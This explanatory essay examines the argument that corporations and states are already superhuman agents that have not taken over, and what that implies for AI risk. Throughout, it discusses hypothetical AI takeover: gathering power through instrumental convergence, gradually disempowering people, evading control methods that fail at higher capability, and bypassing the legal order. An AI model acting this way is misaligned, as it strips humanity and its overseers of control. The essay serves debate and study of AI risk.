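# The argument that corporations are already superintelligences and have not taken over

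## What the claim says, who has made it and the terms it uses

Some writers on artificial intelligence argue that corporations and states are already superhuman agents. These bodies can do things that no single person could, and they often pursue aims at odds with those of the people around them. None of them has taken over the world, so these writers conclude that there is less reason than many suppose to fear that superhuman AI would. The argument has no settled name and is called "the corporate argument" here.

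Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) sets out a fairly standard form of the fear that this argument answers, then looks for weaknesses in it. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or its future.) In this account, companies will probably build AI systems that pursue goals, because systems that can work out for themselves how to reach an objective are worth money. Nobody knows how to give such a system exactly the goals that people want, and training may leave it with different ones. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and control, so a capable system with the wrong goal has a reason to gather both, a tendency that philosophers call instrumental convergence. Such systems might gain control of the future suddenly, through a burst of self-improvement and invention, or gradually, by accumulating power that people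 are less able to get. The prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell have voiced serious concern about risks of this kind.

### The terms

Takeover means that one agent, or a group acting together, gains lasting control over humanity that others cannot reverse. A company that buys up every rival has not taken over in this sense, because courts can break up the monopoly. Neither has a general who seizes control of a country, because other countries can outlast him.

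A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. The holder might or might not use it to take over. Takeover may not require such a lead, because on the gradual route that Grace describes, control could pass from people to many AI systems without any one of them getting far ahead of the rest.

A collective agent is an organisation, such as a corporation or a state, that an observer can describe as pursuing goals through the actions of its members. Most people who compare collective agents to superintelligences talk about corporations, but the comparison applies at least as well to states. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace, argues that the governments of the United States and China are much larger and more powerful than any company, and are therefore the place to look for the most dangerous human organisation.

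Whether a collective agent counts as superhuman depends on what "superhuman" means. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) shaped much of the debate, distinguished three forms of superintelligence, and the introductory website AISafety.info has an article applying them to companies. Speed superintelligence does what a human mind does but much faster, like an accountant who closes a year's books in a minute. Collective superintelligence comes from many minds working at once, as when a coffee chain serves customers in thousands of places. Quality superintelligence thinks better kinds of thoughts than people can. The nearest familiar comparison is between humans. Einstein invented general relativity, which ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to do.

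A corporation comes closest to the collective form of superintelligence. It can design every part of a smartphone, provided that its managers can divide the work into pieces that one person can understand and many people can do in parallel. It cannot write an operating system in a minute, however many programmers it hires. Bostrom reserved "collective superintelligence" for groups far more powerful than any that exist today, so in his terms a large company has strong collective intelligence but is not a superintelligence. Much of the disagreement over whether corporations are "already superintelligent" comes from different uses of the word. People who say yes mean that a firm outdoes any individual at large tasks, which is plainly true, while people who say no usually have speed or quality in mind.

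### How the comparison spread

That quarrel was already under way in 2012, when Sebastian Benthall posted *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* on LessWrong, an internet forum where many people worried about AI. He argued that economists routinely model organisations as having preferences, that many organisations far outdo individuals at whatever they set out to do, and that they work to enhance their own abilities. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran a research institute devoted to AI risk, had objected to him in conversation that a superhuman agent must match or beat people at nearly every skill, from proving theorems to composing music. Being good at digging oil wells would not qualify an organisation, he said, and the size of the skull limits the brains inside it. Benthall answered that only the skills relevant to an agent's goals should count,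 and that organisations also own warehouses of computers. Despite its title, the post concludes that if such organisations exist, people should be concerned about any whose motives are very unlike human ones.

Ramez Naam's *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* (2014) says that entities with vastly more than human intelligence are already working on making themselves more intelligent. "We call them corporations," Naam wrote, and none of them had "achieved transcendence". He did not expect the first smarter-than-human mind to take over the world, though he thought it might get some good job offers. He also believed that companies had little incentive to build strong AI, a premise that no longer holds.

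Naam, a science fiction writer, first published the post on the blog of another, Charles Stross. Two science fiction writers made the comparison again in December 2017. Ted Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, an essay for BuzzFeed, likened the AI of doomsday stories to technology companies. Stross (2018), in *Dude, you broke the future!*, the text of a talk to a hackers' congress in Leipzig, called corporations "very old, very slow AIs". The novelist Cory Doctorow summarized the talk on Boing Boing that December and said he shared the view.

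Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety, examined the analogy in 2018 and concluded that it holds only in part. Grace's 2022 essay used organisations as a counterexample. They are powerful, they seek power and their goals are not quite ours, yet people still keep them more or less under control. The economist Robin Hanson, in Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), wrote that "superintelligent" organisations already exist, and expected law and competition to discipline their AI products much as they discipline other products. More recently, lawyers have used the comparison too. Simon Chesterman's *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) takes the corporation as the leading case of a non-human entity that the law treats as a person, and asks whether the law might treat superintelligent AI the same way. He finds that neither administrative convenience nor moral worth is yet a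 sufficient reason to do so.

### One comparison, three conclusions

Miles noticed that people who accept the comparison disagree, mostly along political lines, about what follows from it. Some conclude that corporations threaten human values just as a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with people's) would, and that society should control them far more tightly or abolish them. Others reply that corporations have helped cause an enormous rise in wealth and well-being over the past couple of centuries, with fairly minor side effects, and see no reason to expect worse from AI. A third group accepts that corporations cause trouble but thinks existing institutions have kept them under control, and hopes to learn from this how to control AI.

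Naam is close to the people who see little to fear, while Hanson is close to those who would rely on the institutions. *Can't we limit damage from AI systems*, another AISafety.info article, attributes to Hanson the idea that competition and liability can limit harm from AI as they limit harm from companies. The article objects that this assumes AI systems will stay inside the legal order, when they might bypass, hijack or destroy it.

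Chiang and Stross concluded that corporations are the real danger. They write about companies and use AI mainly as a way to describe them.

Chiang started from Elon Musk's example of an AI whose task is to pick strawberries and which improves itself until it has covered the whole surface of the Earth with strawberry fields. He thought every technology start-up would behave the same way if it could, growing exponentially, destroying every competitor and ignoring any consequence outside its target. He argued that both the strawberry AI and corporations lack insight, the ability to step back and ask whether the present course is a good idea. The people who run corporations presumably have insight, but he thought capitalism erodes it by requiring them to accept the market's judgment of what is good in place of their own.

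Chiang then argued that billionaires were projecting. They assume that a superintelligent AI will stop at nothing because that was their own attitude, and so Silicon Valley has dreamt up "a devil in their own image". He considered the more cynical view that the companies raise the alarm to distract the public from their trade in users' data. He rejected it, partly because Mark Zuckerberg, who would have gained from the distraction, was complacent about AI. He thought the fears were probably sincere, and better evidence about the people who held them than about machines. He worried instead about the dominance of Google, Facebook and Amazon, which avoided antitrust scrutiny because they did not raise prices for consumers. Hardly anyone could run a business online without Google's services, and Chiang thought this a better thing to worry about than Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. He wanted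 companies to notice the consequences of their conduct and to rethink how they practise capitalism, without abandoning it. Kristian Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* reports a later interview in which Chiang said more generally that fears of technology are best understood as fears of how capitalism will use it.

The suspicion was still current in December 2025, when Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* carried extracts from an essay by James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork. O'Sullivan observed that the people who warn most loudly of superintelligence are the ones building it, and argued that a public which accepts its arrival as inevitable lets a small group of technologists decide the future. In 2017 Chiang could still treat companies and machines as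 rival worries, but O'Sullivan treats them as one because the companies are making the machines.

Stross dated the invention of artificial intelligence to between 1553 and 1844, the year Britain passed a law allowing people to register a company for a fee. He read out a definition by the eighteenth-century lawyer Stewart Kyd, who called a corporation "a collection of many individuals united into one body" that could act in several respects as an individual. In the talk as delivered, he then asked the audience whether that sounded like a piece of software. He likened employees, including chief executives, to the replaceable cells of a body. He argued that all firms end up pursuing revenue, whatever they sell, because they must bring in money to survive. He compared this with the paperclip maximiser, a stock example of an AI that turns everything within reach into paperclips because nobody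 gave it any other aim.

Stross's main example was the car. Car makers, together with the oil, road-building and insurance industries, form a system that has redrawn towns, shaped foreign policy and killed about one and a quarter million people a year in accidents. Stross credited regulation with making cars safer and, at least in theory, cleaner. But regulators often come from the industry they police and keep helping their old colleagues, and rules arrive late. For example, the European requirement that websites warn visitors about cookies, the small files that track them, appeared in 2011, but Stross thought it would have been a good idea in 1993 or 1996. He ended by interpreting the Brexit vote and the election of Donald Trump largely as protests against an establishment that corporations had bent to their needs.

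If that is right, the corporate argument fails at its premise, because something like a takeover has already happened. Stross's own evidence does not show that much. Legislators did get seat belts and crumple zones into cars. By his figures, the typical company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, lasted 60 years in the 1950s and now lasts fewer than 20, which is weak evidence of lasting control. A way of doing business has persisted, but no single firm controls it. His examples do show that companies can gain a harmful influence over government that voters find very hard to undo.

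The psychiatrist Scott Alexander answered Chiang in January 2018 with *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He accepted that a corporation and a future superintelligence would both be non-human optimisers, and that either could trample on human values while understanding them. Facebook's staff know that people enjoy offline friendships, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. Alexander denied that this likeness was reassuring. People call the Pentagon's budget a black hole, he argued, but that isn't evidence about whether black holes exist. Fusion power plants would resemble stars in many ways, but that doesn't prove nobody will build one. He also applied Chiang's method to global warming. By that reasoning, because Hollywood celebrities warn about global warming and Hollywood has a record of harassment,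 global warming must be a projection of the celebrities' own failings. Alexander added that the worry about AI started with Bostrom at Oxford and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and that the technology industry in Silicon Valley took it up later.

Alexander is right about the logic. A person's motives for fearing something do not settle whether it is dangerous, and if a superintelligence would behave like a corporation without restraints, the likeness is a reason for more worry. Some of his readers objected that he had misread the essay, since Chiang was writing about capitalism and using the fear of AI to examine it. One pointed out that the essay could only count against the danger of AI if capitalism were harmless, the reverse of what Chiang believed. This defence works for most of the essay but not all of it, because Chiang did write that the fears, however genuine, need not reflect a real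 threat. His most direct reason was that superintelligence is so poorly defined that one could imagine it taking almost any form.

Alexander's examples count against treating resemblance as evidence. But people who use the comparison to play down the danger of AI, or to show how to manage it, can also point to a track record. Organisations with great power and aims of their own have existed for a long time, and humanity has not lost control to any of them. This record can count as evidence about AI, but only if whatever restrained the organisations would also restrain AI.

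## The argument step by step, and what it can and cannot refute

Grace stated the corporate argument most exactly near the end of her 2022 essay, where she rewrote the standard case for AI risk with "corporation" in place of "AI system". The conclusion is then that corporations will probably ruin the future. Few people believe this, although the premises seem about as plausible as they do for AI.

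| | With AI systems | With corporations in their place |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Any given superhuman AI system is likely to be goal-directed. Goal-directed behaviour is worth money, training can produce it by accident, and a system with some goals has reasons to pursue them more consistently. | Any given corporation is likely to be goal-directed, for much the same reasons. |
| Bad goals | The outcomes these systems want will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe. Acceptable goals are hard to find, while goals that are useful for a time and then deadly are easy to find. Nobody knows how to give a system a chosen goal. | The outcomes corporations want will probably be about as bad. A firm that cares only about revenue may profit for a time, then gather enough influence to do society blatant harm. Nobody knows how to give a corporation a chosen goal. |
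| Power | A set of such systems could take control of the future from people, either quickly, through new technology or self-improvement, or gradually, because greater intelligence brings more power and resources. | A set of corporations could do the same, because a corporation has far greater intelligence than a person. |
| Conclusion | The future will very likely be bad. | The future will very likely be bad. |

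Grace admitted that a couple of pieces of the argument do not apply to corporations. For instance, nobody makes a corporation by machine learning, so that reason for expecting goals is missing, but she did not think the case depended on it. The premise about bad goals applies almost word for word. Her example of a deadly goal for an AI was to maximise a company's revenue, which is roughly what people already think companies do.

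The premise about power is the weak one. Grace defined a superhuman system as one somewhat more capable than the most capable human, and a large company easily meets that definition at any task it can divide among its staff. But being more capable than any one person isn't nearly enough to take control from everyone, and Grace thought the same was true of an AI that is only somewhat superhuman. She pointed out that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, and that it still took years after the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann joined.

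Two years later she tightened the argument with Nathan Young and Josh Hart in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, a page on her research group's wiki. To count as superhuman there, an AI has to match the best person at nearly every task and clearly beat everyone at some. They also spelled out the assumption that nobody makes any special effort to reduce the risk. The corporate objection remains as the last of seven counterarguments. A big firm comes close to passing even the stricter test, since it can hire the best available person for most tasks.

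### What follows if an argument proves too much

An argument proves too much if the same reasoning also supports a plainly false conclusion. This means that either a premise is false or the reasoning relies on an unstated assumption. For example, suppose someone argues that arsenic must be poisonous because it comes out of the ground. The same reasoning would imply that potatoes are poisonous, so the argument is bad. Arsenic is still poisonous, though, and a better argument would explain what it does to the body.

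Grace's substitution can therefore discredit one argument that AI is dangerous, until somebody repairs that argument, and she claimed no more than that. It cannot show that AI is safe. At the end of her essay, she thought existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, though she did not see how anyone could come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

Substituting corporations for AI in the argument for AI risk undermines that argument if it reveals a premise that is false of both. For example, agents with ordinary goals may seldom find it worthwhile to seize everything. But if the premise is false only of corporations, or if the argument relies on an unstated condition that AI will meet and corporations do not, the case for AI risk survives once that difference is added to it.

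Grace expected people to name such conditions. They might say that corporations consist of humans who can rein them in, or that corporations are not smart enough or not coherent enough to destroy the world. She answered that anyone who relies on a difference of this kind must write it into the argument about AI, so that the argument applies to AI and not to corporations. One reader complained that Grace had written the outline herself and was to blame for its omissions, since people had discussed these differences at length. They had, but writing a difference into the argument adds a premise that someone must support with evidence. If corporations are safe because their staff can refuse orders, for example, the argument about AI needs the premise that AI systems will be able to act without people who might refuse. An AI that can do nothing until an employee approves would fall outside the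 argument.

Six differences come up repeatedly. As premises about AI, they are:

- AI systems can have ideas that no human could have, or even recognise as good.
- They can think and act faster than people can respond.
- They can copy and redesign themselves, while a firm cannot duplicate its best engineer.
- Their parts and copies will not refuse orders, leak plans or resign.
- They can come to do without the cooperation of taxpayers, customers and citizens.
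- No other agent of similar power will be there to stop them.

Readers of Grace's essay supplied several of these. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy, *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, called the corporate comparison her weakest point, arguing that employees' interests clash more as a firm grows and adds layers of management, that the humans inside can usually stop it from going too far, and that large conspiracies leak. Another commenter stressed that copies of an AI could pass on what they know by sharing their weights, the numbers in which a model stores what it has learned, while people have to talk and read. Chesterman, who writes about legal personhood, also thinks the analogy with corporations fails in crucial respects, because a corporation's decisions trace back to human agents and shareholders.

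People who reply to Grace tend to list several differences between corporations and AI without saying which matters most. If corporations are harmless mainly because they are slow, a fast AI is dangerous even if it cannot copy itself. But if the main reason is that they have rivals, a fast AI among many other fast AIs might be no more dangerous than a corporation.

### How far the record should change a belief

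Grace used corporations to test an argument. Naam and others treat the fact that corporations haven't taken over as evidence that AI probably won't either. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much that fact can support their conclusion.

Suppose someone is 50% confident that superhuman agents with their own aims tend to take over. If they do have that tendency, let there be a 10% chance of having seen no takeover by now. If they do not, seeing no takeover was certain. If corporations surely belong to the same class as AI, the new confidence is

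(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.09

so the belief falls from 50% to about 9%, which is a very large change.

Now suppose the same person thinks it only 50% likely that corporations resemble AI in the ways that matter. The person also thinks that corporations without the resemblance would never have taken over, however dangerous AI may be. Imagine a thousand possible worlds. In 250 of them, corporations resemble AI and agents of this kind tend to take over, and only 25 of those 250 have avoided a takeover so far. The other 750 have all avoided one. That leaves 775 worlds, and AI is dangerous in 275 of them, so the person's belief that AI is dangerous falls from 50% to about 35%. If the resemblance is only 10% likely, AI is dangerous in 455 of the 955 remaining worlds, and the belief falls only to about 48%.

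These numbers are illustrative, not measured. The 10% is especially doubtful, because it depends on how long a takeover by corporations would take. Someone who expected it to take many centuries might say 50% instead, and then even certainty that corporations and AI are alike would lower the belief only to 33%. In every version, though, the strength of the record as evidence depends on how alike corporations and AI are.

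The calculation also helps explain why the corporate argument rarely changes minds. Take a person who is 90% confident that such agents tend to take over and sees a 50% chance that corporations are like them. With the original 10% figure, the absence of a takeover lowers the first belief only to about 83%, but it lowers the second to about 16%. Someone who already fears AI can therefore reasonably conclude that corporations are probably unlike such agents. Someone who doubted the danger would stay more confident that they are alike.

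### Corporations that nobody restrains

Most people assume that the conclusion about corporations is false, but some readers do not. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a short list by Grace and Young that AI Impacts published in 2024, repeated the demand for an explanation. In the discussion under LessWrong's copy, a reader replied that none was necessary, because some corporations obviously could pose an existential risk if nobody kept them in check. The reader argued that large companies have done massive harm when it was profitable, and would do so more often without penalties. The American stock market has also grown more concentrated, and if that went far enough, a few firms' decisions could affect the whole world. The reader admitted having no exact mechanism in mind and was assuming that global governance had all but disappeared.

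One reader argued that people keep a corporation in check by monitoring it and steering it with incentives and penalties, and that these methods may work less well on AI. Governments already struggle to tax multinational companies, which spend heavily on accountants and political donations. A company with general AI could use vast amounts of reasoning to find loopholes.

This reply has more force against the 2024 version of the argument, which assumes that nobody makes a special effort to reduce the risk. People have made enormous efforts to control corporations through company law, taxes, inspectors and prison sentences for executives. The history of firms under those restraints is weak evidence of what firms would do without them. It is better evidence that restraint can work, and the AI Impacts list uses it that way too. The list responds to the worry that AI will make most decisions and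 people will lose control by noting that companies are more competent than any individual but have not overpowered people. People might likewise keep track of which AI systems are trustworthy and make them compete for users.

One could also defend the conclusion that corporations are dangerous by pointing out that companies are building the most capable AI. If AI destroys humanity, corporations will have destroyed it, and the modified argument will have been right. This may be true, but it doesn't support the case for AI risk, because it assumes that AI is dangerous in order to show that corporations are.

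### "Precedented, therefore harmless"

Yudkowsky thought reasoning from corporations to AI was a fallacy. In *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, a page on the explanatory website Arbital, he wrote that people who argue superintelligences are no more dangerous than corporations are treating something as harmless because it has a precedent.

The label comes from *Harmless supernova fallacy* (Yudkowsky, 2017), which collects bad arguments that would show almost anything to be safe, even an exploding star. In the version from precedent, someone observes that thermonuclear weapons already produce enormous heat by fusing light elements, and that society has kept them away from terrorists, then infers that society could manage a supernova too. Bombs and supernovas do belong to a common class, but the methods that control bombs are useless against supernovas.

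He also thought that calling corporations superintelligences was either "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps proposing whatever comparison gives the answer it wants, or the "noncentral fallacy", which treats an unusual member of a category as though it were typical. And he complained that people who say corporations are the real danger, without first showing that superintelligence is harmless or unlikely, were derailing the discussion. This complaint is only partly fair to Chiang and Stross, who set out to write about corporations.

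Yudkowsky said the charge of fallacy holds to the extent that one accepts the differences he listed between a corporation and a superintelligence, such as faster thought and perfectly cooperative copies. That is the right condition, but it means that calling the argument a fallacy settles very little, because the two sides disagree about how large the difference is. Physicists can calculate that a supernova releases vastly more energy than a bomb, but nobody can do the same calculation for a company and a future AI. Reasoning from precedent is also often sensible. Passengers board a new model of airliner partly because earlier models were safe.

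The charge doesn't apply to Grace, because she never inferred that AI is harmless. Naam is more open to it. Chiang doubted the danger because superintelligence is so poorly defined, so another entry in *Harmless supernova*, "undefinable, therefore harmless", fits him better. A supernova is no less dangerous to a person who cannot say exactly when a shining sun becomes one.

### The claim that AI will keep improving

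Jenner and Treutlein (*Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, 2022) came closer to doing what Grace asked, because they rewrote the premise about power. She had asked whether an AI somewhat more capable than the best human could overpower humanity. They argued that people will keep building more capable systems, which will eventually be able to disempower humanity even if the early ones cannot.

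Jenner and Treutlein gave two reasons to expect that people will eventually want things that are harder to do than disempowering humanity. Some goals, such as preventing all diseases, are very hard to achieve. Competition also makes tasks harder over time. If one political party uses AI to place its advertisements and the other party does the same, winning the election takes a more capable system. They granted that nobody would knowingly build a system that led to disaster. But methods of control might work up to some level of ability and then suddenly fail, or the world might get worse so gradually that nobody noticed.

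Near the end of the post, they wrote that a corporation has no clear way of becoming more powerful than humanity, because it employs relatively few people, who only partly share its aims and find it hard to work together. With extremely good coordination, it might become dangerous. They added that economic competition could lead to very bad outcomes in the long run, but far more slowly than AI improves, if at all.

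This satisfies Grace's demand if the new premise is true. It also makes the argument depend almost entirely on power. Jenner and Treutlein count a system as goal-directed if it fairly reliably brings about some objective, and plenty of companies do that. On their account, a company is safer than an AI mostly because its abilities stop growing at a level humanity can handle. The point about employing few people is strong for a company but weaker for a state that governs more than a billion.

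A reader of their post objected that the level of capability an AI needs to take over will rise over time. The Spanish began the conquest of the Inca Empire with 168 soldiers armed with swords, crossbows and lances, and a much smaller modern force could probably have done the same. Yet no single soldier today can take over even a small city, because other people have modern weapons too and a soldier who plans a coup has to trust his fellow plotters. The reader suggested that people will likewise get better at controlling AI, and may use some AI systems to watch the others.

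One of the authors agreed that the post had not dealt with this well, but expected AI to improve much faster than people's ability to manage it. The same author described a takeover with no dramatic break, in which people still own the economy on paper but increasingly struggle to get what they want from it. The reader was not much alarmed, arguing that people already live among corporations and states that are smarter than they are, and are much better off than in the Stone Age. This reply repeats the corporate argument and has the same difficulty, because companies and states improve at about the speed of the people who deal with them, while Jenner and Treutlein's premise is that AI will improve faster.

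### Governments as the better comparison

Grace wrote about corporations, but governments are more powerful and have done far more harm. Governments have built nuclear arsenals and come close to using them, and some have seized great power at home and brought disaster on millions. Still, no government has ever held power over everybody, and none seems to last forever, so by the strict definition of takeover, states have not succeeded either.

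Companies may also behave better partly because governments constrain them. No government would let a company keep nuclear weapons, and a powerful one would probably curb any firm that threatened to rival it. To that extent, the corporate record is evidence of how agents behave under a stronger agent, and an AI more powerful than every government would have no stronger agent above it. One defender of the comparison with governments imagined a sister Earth where no organisation is larger than a family and people ask whether to form bigger ones. An adviser who told them only about companies would leave out much of what they needed to know.

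*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) treats both corporations and governments as entities with superhuman capabilities, and points out that the law has had to deal for centuries with the harm they do. It also warns that AI agents could obey every existing law and still do damage. Billions of them might make rapid decisions that are individually harmless but destructive in total.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) draws on older and more violent history, such as Viking raids on the coasts of Europe and the tribute feudal lords took from their serfs. It models a misaligned, acquisitive superintelligence that is stronger than humanity and chooses whether to trade with people or steal from them, with no state to enforce rules on either side. The paper argues that catastrophe is not inevitable even then. Earlier work on rulers suggests that the strong are more likely to act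 in the interests of the weak when jurisdictions compete, when the strong have a stable stake in overall prosperity, or when the weak can trade on credit. At least the last two conditions depend on the weak having something that the strong want and cannot get more easily by force. An AI that could do all the work itself might lose nothing by killing people, whereas a lord who killed his serfs lost their tribute.

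## Whether a corporation or a state has goals of its own

The corporate argument assumes that corporations and states pursue goals. People talk as if they do, but "Microsoft intends to increase profits" may only be a short way of saying that its managers and shareholders intend this. If so, the history of corporations is a history of people, and nobody can learn from it how a new kind of agent would behave.

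### The case for group agents

The philosopher Peter French gave an early defence of the premise in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979). He pointed out that a company has an internal decision structure, meaning a chart of posts and levels together with rules about which decisions count as the company's. A decision made through this structure can rest on company policy, whatever private reasons people had for voting for it. French concluded that the company itself acts intentionally and can be held to account. Critics replied that only individuals can intend anything, and that the official chart often differs from how people in a company really make decisions.

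In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Christian List defined an agent as anything that has beliefs about how things are, has goals, and can act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in light of its beliefs. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as agents in this sense, and some scholars of international relations do the same with states, as when they model the Cold War as a game between two strategic players. Physicists believe in electromagnetic fields because they cannot explain certain phenomena without them, and List thought social scientists have the same kind of reason, open to revision, to believe that firms and states have goals. He did not count pedestrians who happen to be on a street, or workers on strike, as group agents, because explaining what they do requires no agent beyond the individuals.

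Philip Pettit, List's frequent co-author, illustrated the distinction in *Five elements of group agency* (2023). Strangers on a beach see a child in danger in the water and form a human chain to reach the child. They act together, but nobody can say what they would have done as a group if the child had been on a crumbling cliff, because they have no procedure for deciding. A company or a church does have procedures for situations it has not met before, and they keep working when the staff change. Unlike ants in a colony, its members must also go along with it knowingly, though they need not do so willingly, so a worker who takes a job to avoid starving is still a member.

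Irina Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, asks whether groups really exist. She contrasts List and Pettit's view with an account of how individuals align their intentions, drawn from the psychologist Michael Tomasello's work on the evolution of morality.

The weak step in List's argument is the inference that a corporation really has goals because it is useful to describe it as having them. Economists know that treating a firm as a single mind is a simplification, and a simplification can make good predictions without being true. Whether the goals are real matters a great deal for deciding whom to blame, but less for the corporate argument. If people can predict what a company will do over decades by assuming that it wants revenue, the company is as dangerous as that conduct makes it, whether or not it has anything like a mind.

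### Three directors and a plant

List and Pettit developed their theory at length in *Group Agency* (2011). Much of it grew out of a puzzle that the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had noticed in courts with several judges. The same puzzle can arise in a boardroom. Suppose three directors agree to open a new plant only if it is both safe and profitable, and then vote.

| | Is it safe? | Is it profitable? | Open it? |
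|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each director's views are consistent, the board contradicts itself when it decides by majority vote, finding that the plant meets both conditions for opening but should stay shut. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. The directors can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the two conditions, in which case the plant opens, or only on the final decision, in which case it stays shut. Whoever chooses the procedure therefore decides whether the plant opens.

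List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, gave an example in which a group's decision departs even further from its members' views. Three workers who own their company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a guard against electrocution. They have agreed to do so if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different condition, so each condition gets two votes out of three, but all three workers vote against giving up the rise. If the company follows the majority on each condition, it will buy the guard even though none of the workers supports doing so.

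List and Pettit proved that other voting rules have the same trouble. Suppose a group wants a rule for turning its members' yes-or-no judgments into group judgments, and wants it to work for any consistent views that members might hold (universal domain), count all members equally (anonymity) and treat every question in the same way (systematicity). If the questions are linked, as they are for the plant, no such rule can guarantee that the group will answer every question, never contradict itself and accept whatever follows from its own views.

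The three directors show why. Two of them think the plant is safe, two think it is profitable, and two think it is not both safe and profitable. A rule that treats members and questions alike must give these three statements the same answer, because each has two supporters. If the board accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, it also contradicts itself, because rejecting the third means holding that the plant is both safe and profitable, while rejecting the first means denying that it is safe. The full proof covers groups of two or more. An even number of members can split equally between "both" and "not both", and the group must then accept both statements or neither.

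A group that wants to be consistent therefore has to give something up. It can rely on its members having similar enough views. Majority voting gives consistent results for an odd number of members if they can be lined up from left to right so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. The group then takes the views of the middle member. It can also stop counting everyone equally and let one person or a small committee settle conflicts, roughly as companies do with their directors, subject to a shareholder revolt. Or it can vote on only some questions and derive the rest from those answers, as the board does if it votes only on safety and profit.

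The group can also leave some questions unanswered. With three linked questions, a rule that requires more than two-thirds of the votes prevents contradictions. Three directors would have to be unanimous, and they disagree on every question about the plant. List and Pettit thought a group that could act only on such wide agreement would usually get nothing done.

*Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit, 2003) argued that every group with purposes will face this dilemma and have to resolve it by imposing consistency on the group as a whole. A political party might vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it decides in September whether to cut other spending, it must either make its answer consistent with its earlier votes or revise them, whatever most members think about that question alone. The members' views still determine the party's position, but nobody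 can work it out by polling them on each question separately. In this sense a group can have a view of its own and act on it.

The theorem is about judgments, though, not desires. It shows that organisations need special arrangements to be consistent, and that these arrangements reduce their members' influence, but not that real organisations succeed in being consistent.

### Why a firm is not a single maximiser

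The AI that people fear most would be much more single-minded than a board of directors. Several mathematical results, known in AI safety as coherence theorems, show roughly that an agent whose choices fit together in certain ways acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some quantity. One common requirement is that its preferences not be circular. A board can easily violate this. Suppose one of three directors ranks expanding first, then holding steady, then selling up. Another ranks holding steady first, then selling, then expanding, and the third ranks selling first, then expanding, then holding steady. Majorities then prefer expanding to holding steady, holding steady to selling, and selling to expanding, so a board that followed each majority in turn would never stop changing its plans.

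Yudkowsky wrote on Arbital that neither corporations nor the people inside them meet the conditions of the coherence theorems. An executive may pass up a profit for fear of personal legal liability, or because of something else in his life. Companies sometimes act as though they want to survive and sometimes as though their executives are lazy. If a company successfully assassinated a rival's chief executive, some of the gain would go to people other than those who had taken the greatest legal risks, so the staff would have less reason to try it than the company would. He thought few companies would ever act as a group against the personal interests of everyone inside them, though he could imagine a board somehow trapping itself into pressing a button that turned everything, including the directors, into paperclips. He also thought that staff would not do whatever it took to keep their company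 alive.

Miles thought a company was "pretty much" an agent, but compared the idea to the economist's model of a person who wants only money, which is useful but leaves out the other things people want. He warned against treating a company's stated goals as exactly the goals it acts on.

Companies also cause harm unintentionally. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people, and an inquiry found that the company running it had been extremely sloppy. According to List, the law held nobody adequately responsible, and he thinks the company itself should be held responsible in such cases. The sinking counts against seeing companies as ruthless profit maximisers, because the ferry company gained nothing from it and a more capable pursuer of profit would have avoided it.

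Yudkowsky's examples, however, are mostly extreme acts. A company that would never kill a rival or destroy itself might still keep pursuing a harmful goal for a very long time.

### The tobacco companies

Arbital mentions the tobacco companies as firms that sometimes acted psychopathically towards the outside world. Historians know a lot about them because lawsuits in the 1990s forced the American companies to release millions of pages of internal papers.

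In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, surveyed the medical research and concluded that it tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In January 1954 most of the large American cigarette manufacturers published an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, in which they said there was no proof that cigarettes caused lung cancer and described people's health as a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". In 1963 Brown & Williamson's chief lawyer wrote privately that nicotine was addictive and that the company was therefore in the business of selling an addictive drug. In 1994 the heads of seven companies, including Brown & Williamson, told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

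The American government sued the tobacco companies in 1999. In 2006, after a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the leading manufacturers had broken racketeering laws by deceiving the public about smoking for about fifty years. She wrote that they had sold their product "with a single-minded focus on their financial success". An appeals court upheld most of the ruling in 2009.

The executives of 1954 had left by 1994, but their successors continued the policy and adapted it as the evidence against smoking grew. This is close to what Pettit requires of a group agent. Someone who assumed in 1954 that the companies would put sales ahead of almost any harm to their customers would have predicted their behavior over the next forty years much better than someone who believed the advertisement.

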